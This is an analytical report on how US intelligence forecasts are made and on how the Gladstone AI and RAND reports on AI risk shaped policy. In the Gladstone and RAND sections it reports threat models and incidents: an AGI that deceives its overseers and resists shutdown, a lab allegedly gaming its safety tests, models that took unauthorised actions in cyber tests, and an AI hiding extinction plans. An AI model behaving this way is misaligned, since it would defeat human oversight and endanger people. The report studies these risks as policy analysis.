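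The agencies turned these duties into working rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in its modern form in 2007. The version in force, *Analytic Standards* (2015) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires analysis to be objective, independent of political consideration, timely and based on all available sources, and adds nine standards of tradecraft. Several address what went wrong over Iraq. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, including a source's access and possible motives, which would have drawn attention to Curveball. They must separate evidence from assumptions and explain what would follow if an important assumption were false. They must also assess plausible alternatives, especially where an improbable event could have serious results, and tell readers when a judgment has changed.

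The 2007 NIE on Iran described an added check on sources, which required the heads of the collecting agencies to submit formal assessments of the strengths, weaknesses and credibility of the sources behind the estimate's critical judgments.

The directive also gives fixed meanings to words of probability, an old source of confusion. In 1951 the estimators wrote of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who helped write the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. He recalled in CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean something much lower. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, their own figures ran from 20 to 80 percent. An analyst must now use one of these sets of terms:

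| Probability | Term | Equivalent term |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the basis for a judgment is. An analyst might call an event unlikely with high confidence because the evidence is strong, or with low confidence because the evidence is scant. The National Intelligence University counts the 2002 Iraq estimate among those that used confidence language without explaining it. The directive now forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence.

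The scale works less well for rare catastrophes. Its lowest term covers probabilities from 1 to 5 percent, and it has no term for a 0.1 percent risk, although a government might spend very differently on that than on a 4 percent risk.

These standards are sensible, but there is little evidence that they make estimates more accurate. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argued that respected insiders had established the agencies' norms without systematic tests, and that some current practices might make analysis worse. Marcoci and colleagues found that single raters applied the standards unreliably and that a dependable assessment took three or more, according to the editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*. A contributor to The Cipher Brief thought analysts seldom used the probability scale, because much of their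 best work consists of quick emails and phone calls. That complaint matters less for NIEs, which are formal documents.

### How accurate are intelligence forecasts?

A more direct test is to compare forecasts with events. Intelligence organisations seldom do this, but *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) reports such a comparison for a Canadian government unit. From March 2005 to December 2011, fifteen analysts covering the Middle East and Africa put numerical probabilities on their forecasts in internal drafts, though not in the finished reports. For example, they gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two specialists from outside the division then recorded what had happened.

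Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts by the square of the error, the rule used above for the Iran missile forecasts. The average divides into three parts:

average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

A forecaster who always gave the overall frequency of events as the probability would have scored 0.240. The analysts lowered that score by 0.182 by giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that did not. Mismatches between their stated probabilities and the actual frequencies raised it by 0.016, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 13 percentage points (the square root of 0.016). In 94 percent of the forecasts, the analysts gave a probability above 50 percent to an event that happened or below 50 percent to one that did not.

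The analysts were mostly underconfident, particularly on harder and more important questions. Mandel and Barnes showed that moving each forecast to a more extreme point on the scale would have reduced the typical gap to under 5 points. Their rule turned 90 percent into certainty and 10 percent into zero. That improves the average on ordinary questions, but for rare disasters it would repeat the false certainty of the 1995 missile estimate. They warned other organisations not to copy the adjustment without first studying their own forecasts.

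The sample also left out about a third of the analysts' 2,315 unconditional forecasts, mainly because their wording was too imprecise to convert into numbers or their outcomes were unclear. When Mandel and Barnes added the imprecise forecasts back as 50% predictions, the average score worsened only to 0.097, so the omissions do not explain the good result.

The questions are a more serious limit. *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) pointed out that 96 percent of the forecasts covered less than a year, and that more than half had perfect or nearly perfect scores of 0 or 0.01. The specialists had rated the questions' difficulty after the events, when a surprise is easier to explain. The scoring rule also treats all events alike, so an analyst who was wrong only once, about a world war, would still have an excellent score.

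A follow-up study, Mandel and Barnes's *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), examined 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words and again found very good calibration with some underconfidence. Both studies are good evidence that Canadian analysts can forecast well in the near term. They do not show how well American agencies forecast, or how well anyone could forecast extinction over thirty years.

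A tournament run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm provides better evidence on how to improve forecasts. Tetlock and Mellers led the winning group, which randomly assigned some forecasters to short training in probability or to work in teams. Both training and teamwork improved accuracy. The best teams scored about as well as the Canadian analysts over similar periods. Outside assessors could copy these methods cheaply, though the experiments tested them on questions that would soon have answers.

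Scoring finished reports is harder. One study found that an internal prediction market, in which American intelligence staff traded on future events, was more accurate than intelligence reports. The reports did not state numbers, so analysts had to read them and guess what probability each implied, which left more room for dispute. *Too soon to tell*, a reply to that study, found that these analysts' personal forecasts were as accurate as the market's, and that the probabilities they read into the reports closely followed their own opinions.

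### Pressure on the Council in 2025

Good standards do limited good if analysts fear the consequences of applying them. Early in 2025 the White House asked the NIC whether Venezuela's government was directing the gang Tren de Aragua in the United States, according to Just Security. The answer mattered legally because President Trump was relying on such a link to deport Venezuelans under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which applies to wartime and to invasions by foreign governments.

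The NIC concluded in February that such coordination was unlikely. Joe Kent, the acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, then asked the analysts to "rethink" the assessment. In leaked emails, he said he wanted a revision that no one could use against Gabbard or the president. CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* notes that officials can have legitimate reasons to request a new assessment, such as new evidence, but that protecting the Director from embarrassment is not one of them.

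In their memorandum of 7 April, the National Intelligence Council's *Venezuela* (2025), the analysts kept their conclusion that the Venezuelan government "probably" had no policy of cooperating with the gang. Under Directive 203, "probably" means a likelihood of 55 to 80 percent, so they left considerable room for the view that it did. The memorandum also recorded the view of FBI analysts that some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members travel to the United States.

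In May, weeks after the assessment, Gabbard dismissed the NIC's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence, according to Defense One's *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump’s Venezuela-gang claims* (2025). WOKV reported that the office also said, without giving examples, that the two had opposed Trump. ODNI later said in a fact sheet that Gabbard had removed former NIC leaders for leaking classified information to reporters.

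Leaking would be a proper reason to dismiss an official, whatever the assessment said. But the stated reasons changed, and the dismissals came soon after an unwelcome judgment, so other analysts could reasonably link the dismissals to the judgment. The Director appoints the members of the NIC (Best, 2009, *The National Intelligence Council*), and Directive 203 does not protect their jobs. The directive's main safeguard for analysts is an ombuds, an official who hears complaints about politicisation in confidence. The ombuds works independently but reports to one of the Director's deputies.

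In August 2025 Gabbard also closed the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the NIC's *Global Trends* report on the long-term future every four years. ODNI said the group had neglected its purpose and that a draft of the next report broke tradecraft standards to promote a political agenda. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials told *The New York Times* that the group was closed because the report's treatment of climate change was an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Outsiders cannot judge whether the draft broke tradecraft standards without seeing it. The closure ended the agencies' regular public forecast of the period in which many of the gravest AI risks would arise.

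*US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) reports that the CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the NIC in 2025, during a dispute with Gabbard's office. Gabbard resigned in June 2026, and the acting director removed roughly fifty staff that month. Jay Clayton took over in August. By November the CIA was again co-writing some assessments, and one official called Clayton a good steward who recognised the NIC's value.

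Officials still disagree about how much damage remains. People familiar with the NIC told Banco and Landay that it was producing assessments more slowly, while an ODNI official said output was close to historical levels. Two former officials and a current one also said that some analysts now avoid writing assessments that contradict the White House because they fear retaliation. The officials did not name the topics involved, so outsiders cannot tell whether AI is among them.

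## What did the State Department's contractor report on AI say, and what followed?

A government that dislikes a contractor's conclusion can decline to hire the firm again, but it cannot fire the authors the way Gabbard fired the leaders of the National Intelligence Council. Gladstone AI used that independence in *Defense in Depth*, which advised the State Department that Congress should make it illegal to train AI models above a certain size.

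The department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which usually deals with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, commissioned the work. According to TIME, the bureau invited bids in October 2022 for a report that would help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won a $250,000 contract that November, the month ChatGPT was released. A year later it submitted a technical study, Harris, Harris and Beall's *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (2023), and the action plan followed in February 2024.

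The bureau's decision was narrow, but the plan covered criminal law, export controls, a new federal agency and a treaty. Eisenhower similarly asked the Gaither Committee about shelters and received a much broader report. But Gladstone may have been hired to write a plan this broad. The plan cites the earlier survey as "Deliverable 2", so the contract probably listed several products. Only the contract's terms of reference would show whether a legislative program was one of them.

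### The argument

The survey starts from the fact that developers were using about four times as much computing power each year to train their leading models. Four years at that rate is a 256-fold increase, and models trained with more computing power had consistently been more capable. The authors thought it plausible that the next generation of models, if weaponised, would create risks like those of weapons of mass destruction.

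The first of the two dangers is weaponisation, which covers deliberate uses such as cyberattacks, disinformation and the design of biological weapons. An attacker could steal a model instead of building one, or download one whose developer had published its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. According to the survey, adapting a model for such a purpose would cost hundreds of dollars.

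The second danger is loss of control. Gladstone defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that outperforms humans in all economically and strategically important domains. A system that good at reaching goals would discover that staying switched on, gaining resources and deceiving its overseers help with almost any goal. If its developers had given it slightly the wrong goal, it might do these things even though nobody wanted it to. In a passage quoted by VentureBeat, the report calls such a system dangerous "simply because it is a highly competent optimizer".

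The inference from what would help an ideal optimiser to what a trained model will do is doubtful. The report conceded that the degree of this risk was uncertain and that, without direct evidence either way, one had to rely on theory. In *On the Gladstone Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) argued that the report had understated the danger. He thought that even if developers gave AI systems the right goals, competition might lead people to voluntarily hand them more and more decisions.

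Gladstone also argues that competition drives both dangers. The first company to build AGI would probably collect most of the profits, so each company has an immediate reason to build larger models and much less reason to pay for safety or for protecting its model weights.

### The plan

Harris and colleagues proposed their measures in sequence. In the first one to three years, the executive branch would impose temporary safeguards on developers, tighten control over chips and other supplies, and set up an "AI Observatory" to track the technology. Meanwhile, the executive branch would train officials, agree on warning signs, write contingency plans, and fund safety research. Congress would then create a licensing agency, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, and make developers liable for harm, in some cases criminally. A treaty, an international agency to verify compliance, and a joint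 system of supply controls with allies would come last.

The early controls are meant to allow time for the remaining measures, but officials would impose them before they had the expertise to design them well. The authors answered that AI develops so fast that events could overtake an ordinary policy process.

The report said officials should "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with jail as a possible penalty. Edouard Harris, the firm's chief technology officer, told TIME that he and his colleagues had spent a long time looking for a way around such a ban, but that a developer cannot take back a model once it is public. The licensing agency would have emergency powers, up to a general moratorium, and companies could sue for their losses if the emergency turned out to be unjustified.

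### Thresholds and breakout time

The plan sorted models mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. In the example that Mowshowitz reproduced, the first regulated tier began at 10^23 operations and a stricter one at 10^24. A score of 70 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, could also put a model in the stricter tier. No one could train a model with 10^25 operations or more, because the risk of losing control was supposedly too high. An outside estimate put GPT-4, then a year old, above that limit, at 2.1 × 10^25.

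Gladstone derived such limits from "breakout time", a term borrowed from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a country would need to make enough material for one bomb. For AI it means the time an actor would need to train a model equal to the current best from scratch. In simplified form:

breakout time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

Harris and colleagues used an 18-month breakout time for a GPT-4 equivalent as an example. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of the period, has a rated speed of about 989 trillion operations a second. If a developer achieves 40 percent of that, or roughly 4 × 10^14, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10^22 operations over 18 months (about 4.7 × 10^7 seconds). At that rate, training a GPT-4 equivalent in 18 months would take about 1,100 chips. A regulator who wanted 18 months' warning would have to keep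 every unlicensed group below that number.

The calculation goes out of date quickly, because better methods reduce the operations needed. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that beat the original GPT-4 on standard tests. By the formula, training it on 2,048 chips of similar speed should have taken about ten months, but it took less than two. Gladstone had foreseen the problem. It called for worst-case assumptions and regular updates, and conceded that controls on computing power might eventually become impractical. It suggested that the new agency might then block the publication of research on efficiency, though it admitted that this could hurt American industry and might not be feasible.

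The thresholds drew most of the criticism. Mowshowitz supported a tiered system but thought the ban should begin no lower than 10^27 operations, because the suggested tiers would have forced the industry backwards. One of the report's authors replied under his article that all the numbers were illustrative and were described that way in several places in the report. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but answered that people would treat the numbers as a proposal anyway. He was right, since a busy official who wants to know what a licensing scheme would mean in practice will look at the only figures available.

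### What the interviews can support

The report's newest evidence came from people inside the AI companies. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* describes one worker who complained of a "lax approach to safety" and another who said their company expected AGI soon but had no adequate way to contain it. A person with "direct knowledge" of one company thought it was gaming its safety tests by tuning models to pass questions the company knew in advance. In a thread announcing the report, Edouard Harris added that staff at one company joked that their poor security was doing more for America's adversaries than the adversaries were doing for themselves.

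The report named neither the speakers nor their employers. Jeremie Harris, the firm's chief executive, said that many of them feared losing their influence over important decisions if they spoke publicly. That is a good reason for anonymity, but the accused company cannot answer, and a reader cannot tell whether two complaints came from the same person. Intelligence analysts also hide their sources' names, but since the Iraq failure they have had to describe each source's access and possible motives, whereas "direct knowledge" describes only access.

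Mowshowitz believed the stories but thought they should not persuade a sceptic. Gladstone had spoken to about two hundred people and quoted only a few, who might well have been the most worried. Mowshowitz wanted to know what percentage of those asked thought their company was unprepared. That figure would have made the interviews much stronger evidence, and it would have been easy to collect.

People have since said similar things under their own names. Steven Adler, who had led safety work at OpenAI, called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble" after he left, as Fortune (2025) reported. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of the leading companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automation of AI development, according to Fortune (2026). So Gladstone did not invent the worry, and more than a few malcontents share it. But the allegation about gamed tests is no easier to check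 than it was in 2024.

The probabilities are weaker evidence than the interviews. According to the thread that Mowshowitz quoted, Gladstone "quietly polled a handful" of researchers in December 2023 about the chance of ending up on a path to an AI catastrophe during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent. Someone who expects disaster in 2035 might believe that the path to it began in 2024, so these figures are not the chance of a catastrophe in 2024 itself. A 2022 poll of machine learning researchers used a clearer question, and the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe.

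The plan's executive summary gives no probability of catastrophe. It argues that the plan needs a wide margin of safety because the risks are severe, uncertain and irreversible, and it calls the proposed measures "proportionate to the magnitude and urgency of the risk". A wide margin makes sense when a mistake is permanent, but this argument would justify a reporting rule as easily as a ban. Choosing between them requires some estimate of how much risk each would remove and what its drawbacks would be. The authors acknowledged that excessive regulation might harm innovation, and they asked specialists to vet their recommendations because some might be flawed.

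### The firm's interests

Gladstone sells AI briefings and training to government, and its plan recommends more AI training for government, two facts that TIME reported together. The firm therefore had a financial interest in its own advice, but a fairly small one, because most of the plan would have brought it no obvious business. Mark Beall, the third author, led the design of the Defense Department's AI education strategy before he co-founded Gladstone, according to Thunderbird School of Global Management's *Mark Beall*, so he probably believed in training officials before he began selling that training.

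Beall's next job attracted more attention. He had left Gladstone by the time the report came out, and on the day of publication he launched Americans for AI Safety, a political fundraising group that wanted to pass AI safety legislation by the end of 2024. One of the three authors had therefore gone straight from assessing the danger to raising money for a response to it. The timing does not prove that he wrote the report with the campaign in mind, since a year of alarming interviews could have persuaded him to start campaigning.

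The firm described itself as independent. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that he and his co-founders had started Gladstone because the government lacked technical advice free of both big technology companies and ideological groups. He added that the firm would next brief policymakers, focusing on action "consistent with the action plan". Mowshowitz noted that effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much work on AI risk, had not paid for the report. The brothers also came from the start-up world that their proposals would have restricted, and had little to gain there by offending people in it.

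Edouard Harris wrote that the team began "with concerns, but no preconceptions" and looked for reasons to change its mind. This is hard to accept in full, because he and his brother had left their previous company over these concerns and had been briefing officials on AI risk since 2021. The bureau hired people who already believed the danger was serious, much as the organisers of Team B had, although here the reason may have been that few others had studied the subject and bid for the work. The bureau also had a mild interest in the outcome, because a new class of weapons would have enlarged its responsibilities.

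### From a contractor's view to a "government report"

Most headlines were literally accurate. Fox Business' *US-funded report issues urgent AI warning of 'uncontrollable' systems turning on humans* identifies the source of the funding. Claims Journal's *Government Commissioned Report* (2024) goes on to state as fact that AI is creating new categories of weapons of mass destruction. A reader who saw only these headlines would reasonably assume that the State Department agreed with the report, but the department had not answered TIME's requests for comment.

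The firm's publicity made the mistake easier. Its press release, as quoted in the AI Industry Foundation's *The Gladstone AI Reports*, called the document a "government-wide Action Plan". The plan was meant for the whole government, but no part of the government had adopted it. Even Mowshowitz, who read much of the report closely, told his readers that they now had "a government report" they might feel permitted to take seriously. That permission may have mattered more than any argument in the report to officials or journalists who had thought the subject disreputable.

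### What the government did

TIME asked the State Department whether the bureau had added AI to its list of monitored risks, which would be the most direct test of the report's influence. The department did not reply.

Congress has not created the licensing agency, and no federal law forbids training a model above a set size. Greg Allen of the think tank CSIS had told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt such a ban without an outside shock.

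Other measures resemble parts of the plan, but their dates or authors usually suggest that they did not come from it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report very large training runs, came out in October 2023, before Gladstone submitted either the survey or the plan. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, before Gladstone had its contract. Those controls expanded until the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which would have set rules on access to computing power worldwide, and President Trump then rescinded the framework (CNAS, 2025).

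In July 2025 the White House published its *AI Action Plan*. Although Gladstone's report was also called an action plan, the two have no visible connection. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists the White House plan's authors as Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, and says that its goals included "winning the AI race". The plan supported open-source AI, which might have led to prison under Gladstone's proposals. The two documents are most similar on security. Researchers at IAPS, a think tank, welcomed the White House's call for high-security data centers for military and intelligence use, and Gladstone had urged something similar three months earlier. Others had too, and several groups could easily have reached the idea of protecting military computers independently.

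A later executive order comes nearer to Gladstone's idea of official checks before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* explains that security agencies are to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities, then ask participating developers for access to any model above the threshold for up to 30 days before its first release. Gladstone wanted an agency that could refuse permission, and its example thresholds were based mostly on how much computing went into a model and partly on the model's score in a general knowledge test.

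There is no public evidence that any of these measures came from the report. The firm's many briefings could still have changed what officials believed without any document showing it.

### The superintelligence report

In April 2025 the Harris brothers published a second long study, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), this time without a stated government sponsor. They asked how the United States might build and protect an AI system far more capable than humans. They spent a year on the study and interviewed more than a hundred people, including former special forces soldiers, with whom they toured a data center.

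The tour produced their most concrete finding. One former soldier estimated that a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of the facility, which had cost about $2 billion, and the site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. The authors sensibly blacked out the method, so readers can't check the estimate. They also pointed out that one Taiwanese company makes 70 percent of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that supervise a server even when it is switched off, and that anyone who corrupted those chips could get into the servers.

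The contractor was less careful about espionage. It wrote that all the leading American AI companies were "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party, and that, according to insiders, foreign states had been regularly stealing the weights of leading models. In a footnote, it called these concerns justified and listed public cases, including phishing emails to OpenAI staff, a Google engineer who took trade secrets, and the theft of a Microsoft key that opened customers' data. Those cases show that Chinese spies and hackers are interested in American technology companies, which few people doubt, but none of them involved the theft of a model's weights.

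Gladstone's emphasis had also changed. In 2024 it wanted to slow the race between companies. In 2025 it wrote that the race to superintelligence was "already on" and described how America could win a possibly permanent advantage, although it still warned that the result might be impossible to control. The change may reflect new evidence, or a new administration that was more interested in beating China. Gladstone has no known role in the government's 2026 AI measures.

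### Which warnings held up?

| Warning or forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2023: AI very likely to show at least some of three abilities within three years (catastrophic malware attacks, help with bioweapon design, directing swarms of agents) | Came true at least for agents, which developers now run in large teams |
| 2023: AI will "plausibly" bring risks on the scale of weapons of mass destruction within four years | Not yet due, and hard to disprove |
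| Poll: 4 to 20 percent chance of starting on a path to catastrophe in 2024 | No catastrophe that year, but no one can tell whether a "path" began |
| 2024: a leaked model from the 10^24 tier could seriously endanger national security | Developers have since published much stronger models, with no known catastrophe |
| 2025: AI to write 75 percent of the code at leading labs by the end of that year, according to insiders | AI now writes most of it |

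The first forecast was easy to meet because it required only one of three abilities, but its cyber part is no longer fanciful. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after their models took unauthorised actions during tests of cyber skills. Fortune reports that those actions either caused real harm or could have.

Of the report's warnings, the one about open models looks least accurate so far. Gladstone's example rules would have required securing the weights of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and anyone can now download far better models. A regulator who had followed the example in 2024 would have imposed a heavy burden to prevent a harm that has not happened, though a defender could say that the harm may come later or that the report said only "could".

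The contractor's argument about competition is stronger. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies and found that plans for controlling very capable systems were the weakest area across the industry. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the grading, has long campaigned on the subject, and four of the companies did not answer its survey. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are evidence against the argument, since both companies stopped work that their rivals could continue.

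Other specialists have since supported the claim that the companies could not keep out a determined state. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) wrote in 2025 that most leading AI companies remained unprepared for the most capable state attackers. Harris and Harris thought that most American labs had improved their security somewhat since the first report.

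## How did RAND's AI work influence the White House, and who objected?

No one has traced a federal measure to Gladstone's report, but RAND staff helped draft Executive Order 14110, a broad set of federal instructions on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, and Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist there, were well placed to contribute because both had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House before joining RAND in 2022.

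Most of what outsiders know about RAND's role comes from a December 2023 Politico article, which Senator Ted Cruz summarised in a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. According to Cruz, Politico found that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in Section 4 of the order, on safety and security. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Without seeing the drafts, outsiders cannot tell how much of RAND's wording the order kept.

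Section 4 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. Any company that trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training, who held the model's weights and how it protected them (Federal Register, 2023). It also had to report the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something harmful. Until official testing guidance existed, companies had to include any results on biological weapons, software flaws and self-replication, among other subjects. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

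### Did the order copy RAND's recommendations?

Cruz, then the senior Republican on the committee, wrote that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" a RAND official had given Congress. Alstott (2023) made those recommendations to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before the order, in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*. Readers can check Cruz's claim by comparing that document with the order.

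| Alstott's recommendation | Section 4 of the order |
|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large training runs | Owners report the clusters; cloud companies would report foreign customers who train large models |
| Developers keep models above 10^26 operations secure | Developers describe their security for such models |
| Independent assessors review these models, and unsafe ones can be held back | Developers report the results of their own tests |
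| A legal safe harbor for sharing safety problems | None |
| Sellers of synthetic genetic material and equipment check their customers | The government encourages sellers to screen customers, and federally funded buyers must use sellers that follow its framework |
| Sellers screen the genetic material for danger | The same framework covers this |

Cruz was right about the subjects, since Section 4 deals with five of the six. But the order was much weaker than what Alstott had called for in his testimony. It mostly made companies report what they were doing, while Alstott wanted the government to set requirements. He compared the independent review he proposed to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, but the order gave no one comparable power to stop a model's release.

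The order's threshold for clusters was also looser than Alstott's example of more than 10,000 advanced chips. The order set it at 10^20 operations a second, which would take about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at a rated speed of roughly 10^15 each. Counting the chip's faster low-precision arithmetic, it would take about 50,000, or about five times Alstott's number.

The best sign of borrowing is that the testimony and the order both use the figure of 10^26 operations, but this does not show who thought of it first. If RAND staff were already sending drafts to the White House in September, both texts may have come from that work, and a White House official could have suggested the number.

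President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the White House (2025) later notified Congress. In September 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a rule for regular reports but never finished it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), some similar tasks returned in Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary checks of new models.

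### The donor and the trusteeship

Most of the objections to RAND's role concerned Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has strong ties to effective altruism and has long paid for work on catastrophic AI risk. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023) records a gift of $5.5 million in April 2023, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records one of $10.5 million that October. These total $16 million, so Politico's "more than $15 million" and Cruz's $16 million refer to the same two gifts. Open Philanthropy recommended a separate $14 million for biosecurity.

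RAND takes in well over $300 million a year, mostly from government, so the two AI gifts were about 5 percent of a year's income at most. They were probably a far larger share of its AI budget. The first gift, in April, is more relevant to the order because it could have paid people who worked on it. The second gift's timing looks bad because it arrived in the same month as the order, but the drafting must have been well advanced by then.

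While RAND was helping with the order, Matheny was also one of the first five members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, one of the companies the order would regulate. The trust could choose some of Anthropic's directors and would eventually choose most of them. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, trustees serve one-year terms and have no financial interest in the company. The lack of a financial interest removes the most obvious motive for favouring Anthropic, but a trustee still has a duty to the company's mission and hears its arguments more often than its competitors'.

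He had already left the Trust when Cruz wrote, in September 2024, that he was a member. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* records that he left in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. Politico published its story that month, but VentureBeat reported at the time that his term was due to end on 31 December anyway.

Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. It is a separate foundation, but it has ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, and Holden Karnofsky, one of the foundation's leaders, is married to Anthropic's president.

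Cruz inferred from these ties that RAND had helped to write rules that favoured established AI companies. Reporting rules can have that effect if small companies can't afford to comply. But Alstott had described the threshold, 10^26 operations, as several times more than anyone had used to train a model. It therefore exempted small companies, and the first to cross it would probably be OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

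He also inferred that the order would let the government control speech. He pointed out that the Department of Homeland Security had hired RAND to study misinformation, and concluded that RAND's part in the order was a continuation of that work. The contracts do not show that the same researchers worked on the order. Its reporting requirements dealt mostly with weapons, hacking and security, although one item, the use of software to "influence real or virtual events", was vague enough to cause concern.

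Members of both parties on the House Science Committee had raised a different objection in December 2023, when they heard that the government's new AI Safety Institute might fund research at RAND. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* quotes their letter, which told the institute's parent agency to hold AI safety research to the same scientific standards as other federal research. Their objection is better than Cruz's in one respect, because weak evidence is a problem whoever funds the research.

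### RAND's reply

Sella Nevo, who ran a RAND center partly funded by Open Philanthropy, told VentureBeat that the Politico article had a "conspiratorial tone". He said that RAND had been giving research to policymakers for decades and that "it is literally what we do". He thought the ties to effective altruism were unsurprising because few other people had worked on AI security until recently. He also said that his center had no direct part in the order, and that the order's requirements on protecting model weights repeated promises companies had made to the White House months earlier. Those promises are evidence that RAND did not invent Section 4, since at least one of the section's main subjects was already government policy.

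RAND's formal defence is its rules, but they protect its published findings much better than its advice. A note in Alstott's testimony lists training and screening for conflicts of interest, mandatory disclosure by staff, publication of who paid for each study, and a "robust and exacting" review of research publications. According to the same note, testimony is not a research publication, so RAND's reviewers did not have to approve the six recommendations as they would a research report. Drafts sent privately to the White House are even further from that process.

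### The Homeland Security assessment

RAND's published work on AI is not consistently alarming, which is evidence against the claim that Open Philanthropy's money bought alarming conclusions. RAND's largest official assessment of AI risk came from the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which ordered estimates of catastrophic risk over thirty years. The Department of Homeland Security assigned the work to a federally funded research and development center that RAND runs for it. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan, et al., 2024) covered six hazards, including AI.

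| Hazard | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Deeply uncertain, with no figure |
| Asteroid or comet impact | One causing global devastation about every 10 million years |
| Severe climate change | Less than 1 percent for warming of more than 4°C |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century from negligible to more than 80 percent |
| Severe pandemic | Natural pandemics increasing; little evidence about engineered ones |
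| Supervolcano | A supereruption about every 15,000 years |

The team searched databases for unclassified studies and summarised what it found. This works well for volcanoes, which leave a geological record. A rate of one supereruption every 15,000 years gives a chance of about 0.2 percent over the thirty years Congress asked about (30 ÷ 15,000). For AI, the team found little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling. The law called for estimates only where they were feasible and credible, so the team could decline to give one for AI.

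They did conclude that AI makes other catastrophes worse, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and that it might destabilise governments and economies or leave humans without control of their future. Treating AI as something that worsens other risks helps in practice because a government that prepares for pandemics is also preparing for those that AI might help to cause. But it makes the total risk harder to calculate. If AI raises the risk of a pandemic, the increase belongs in both the AI and pandemic rows of the table, so adding the rows counts it twice.

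A literature review also reflects the slant of the literature. Much of the writing on AI catastrophe comes from people who already thought the danger serious, some of them with Open Philanthropy's support. The study thanks Matheny for advice and Alstott for introductions to other scholars. But Homeland Security paid for the study, Congress had chosen most of its subjects, and its discussion of AI mainly describes how little anyone knew.

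### The extinction study

A year later, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025), a study of whether AI could plausibly kill every human being. It examined three scenarios: nuclear war, engineered disease, and deliberate changes to the climate. Lathrop and Moon had also worked on the Homeland Security assessment.

Extinction was hard to reach in all three scenarios because people are numerous, adaptable and spread over the whole planet. RAND's researchers thought a nuclear war was unlikely to kill everyone, even if it used all existing weapons. A disease would have to reach isolated communities, or something else would have to kill the survivors. The climate scenario would need industrial production on a scale that people might notice in time. In each scenario, an AI system would also need to have extinction as a goal, gain control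 of important physical systems, deceive people about what it was doing, and keep running after its human maintainers had died.
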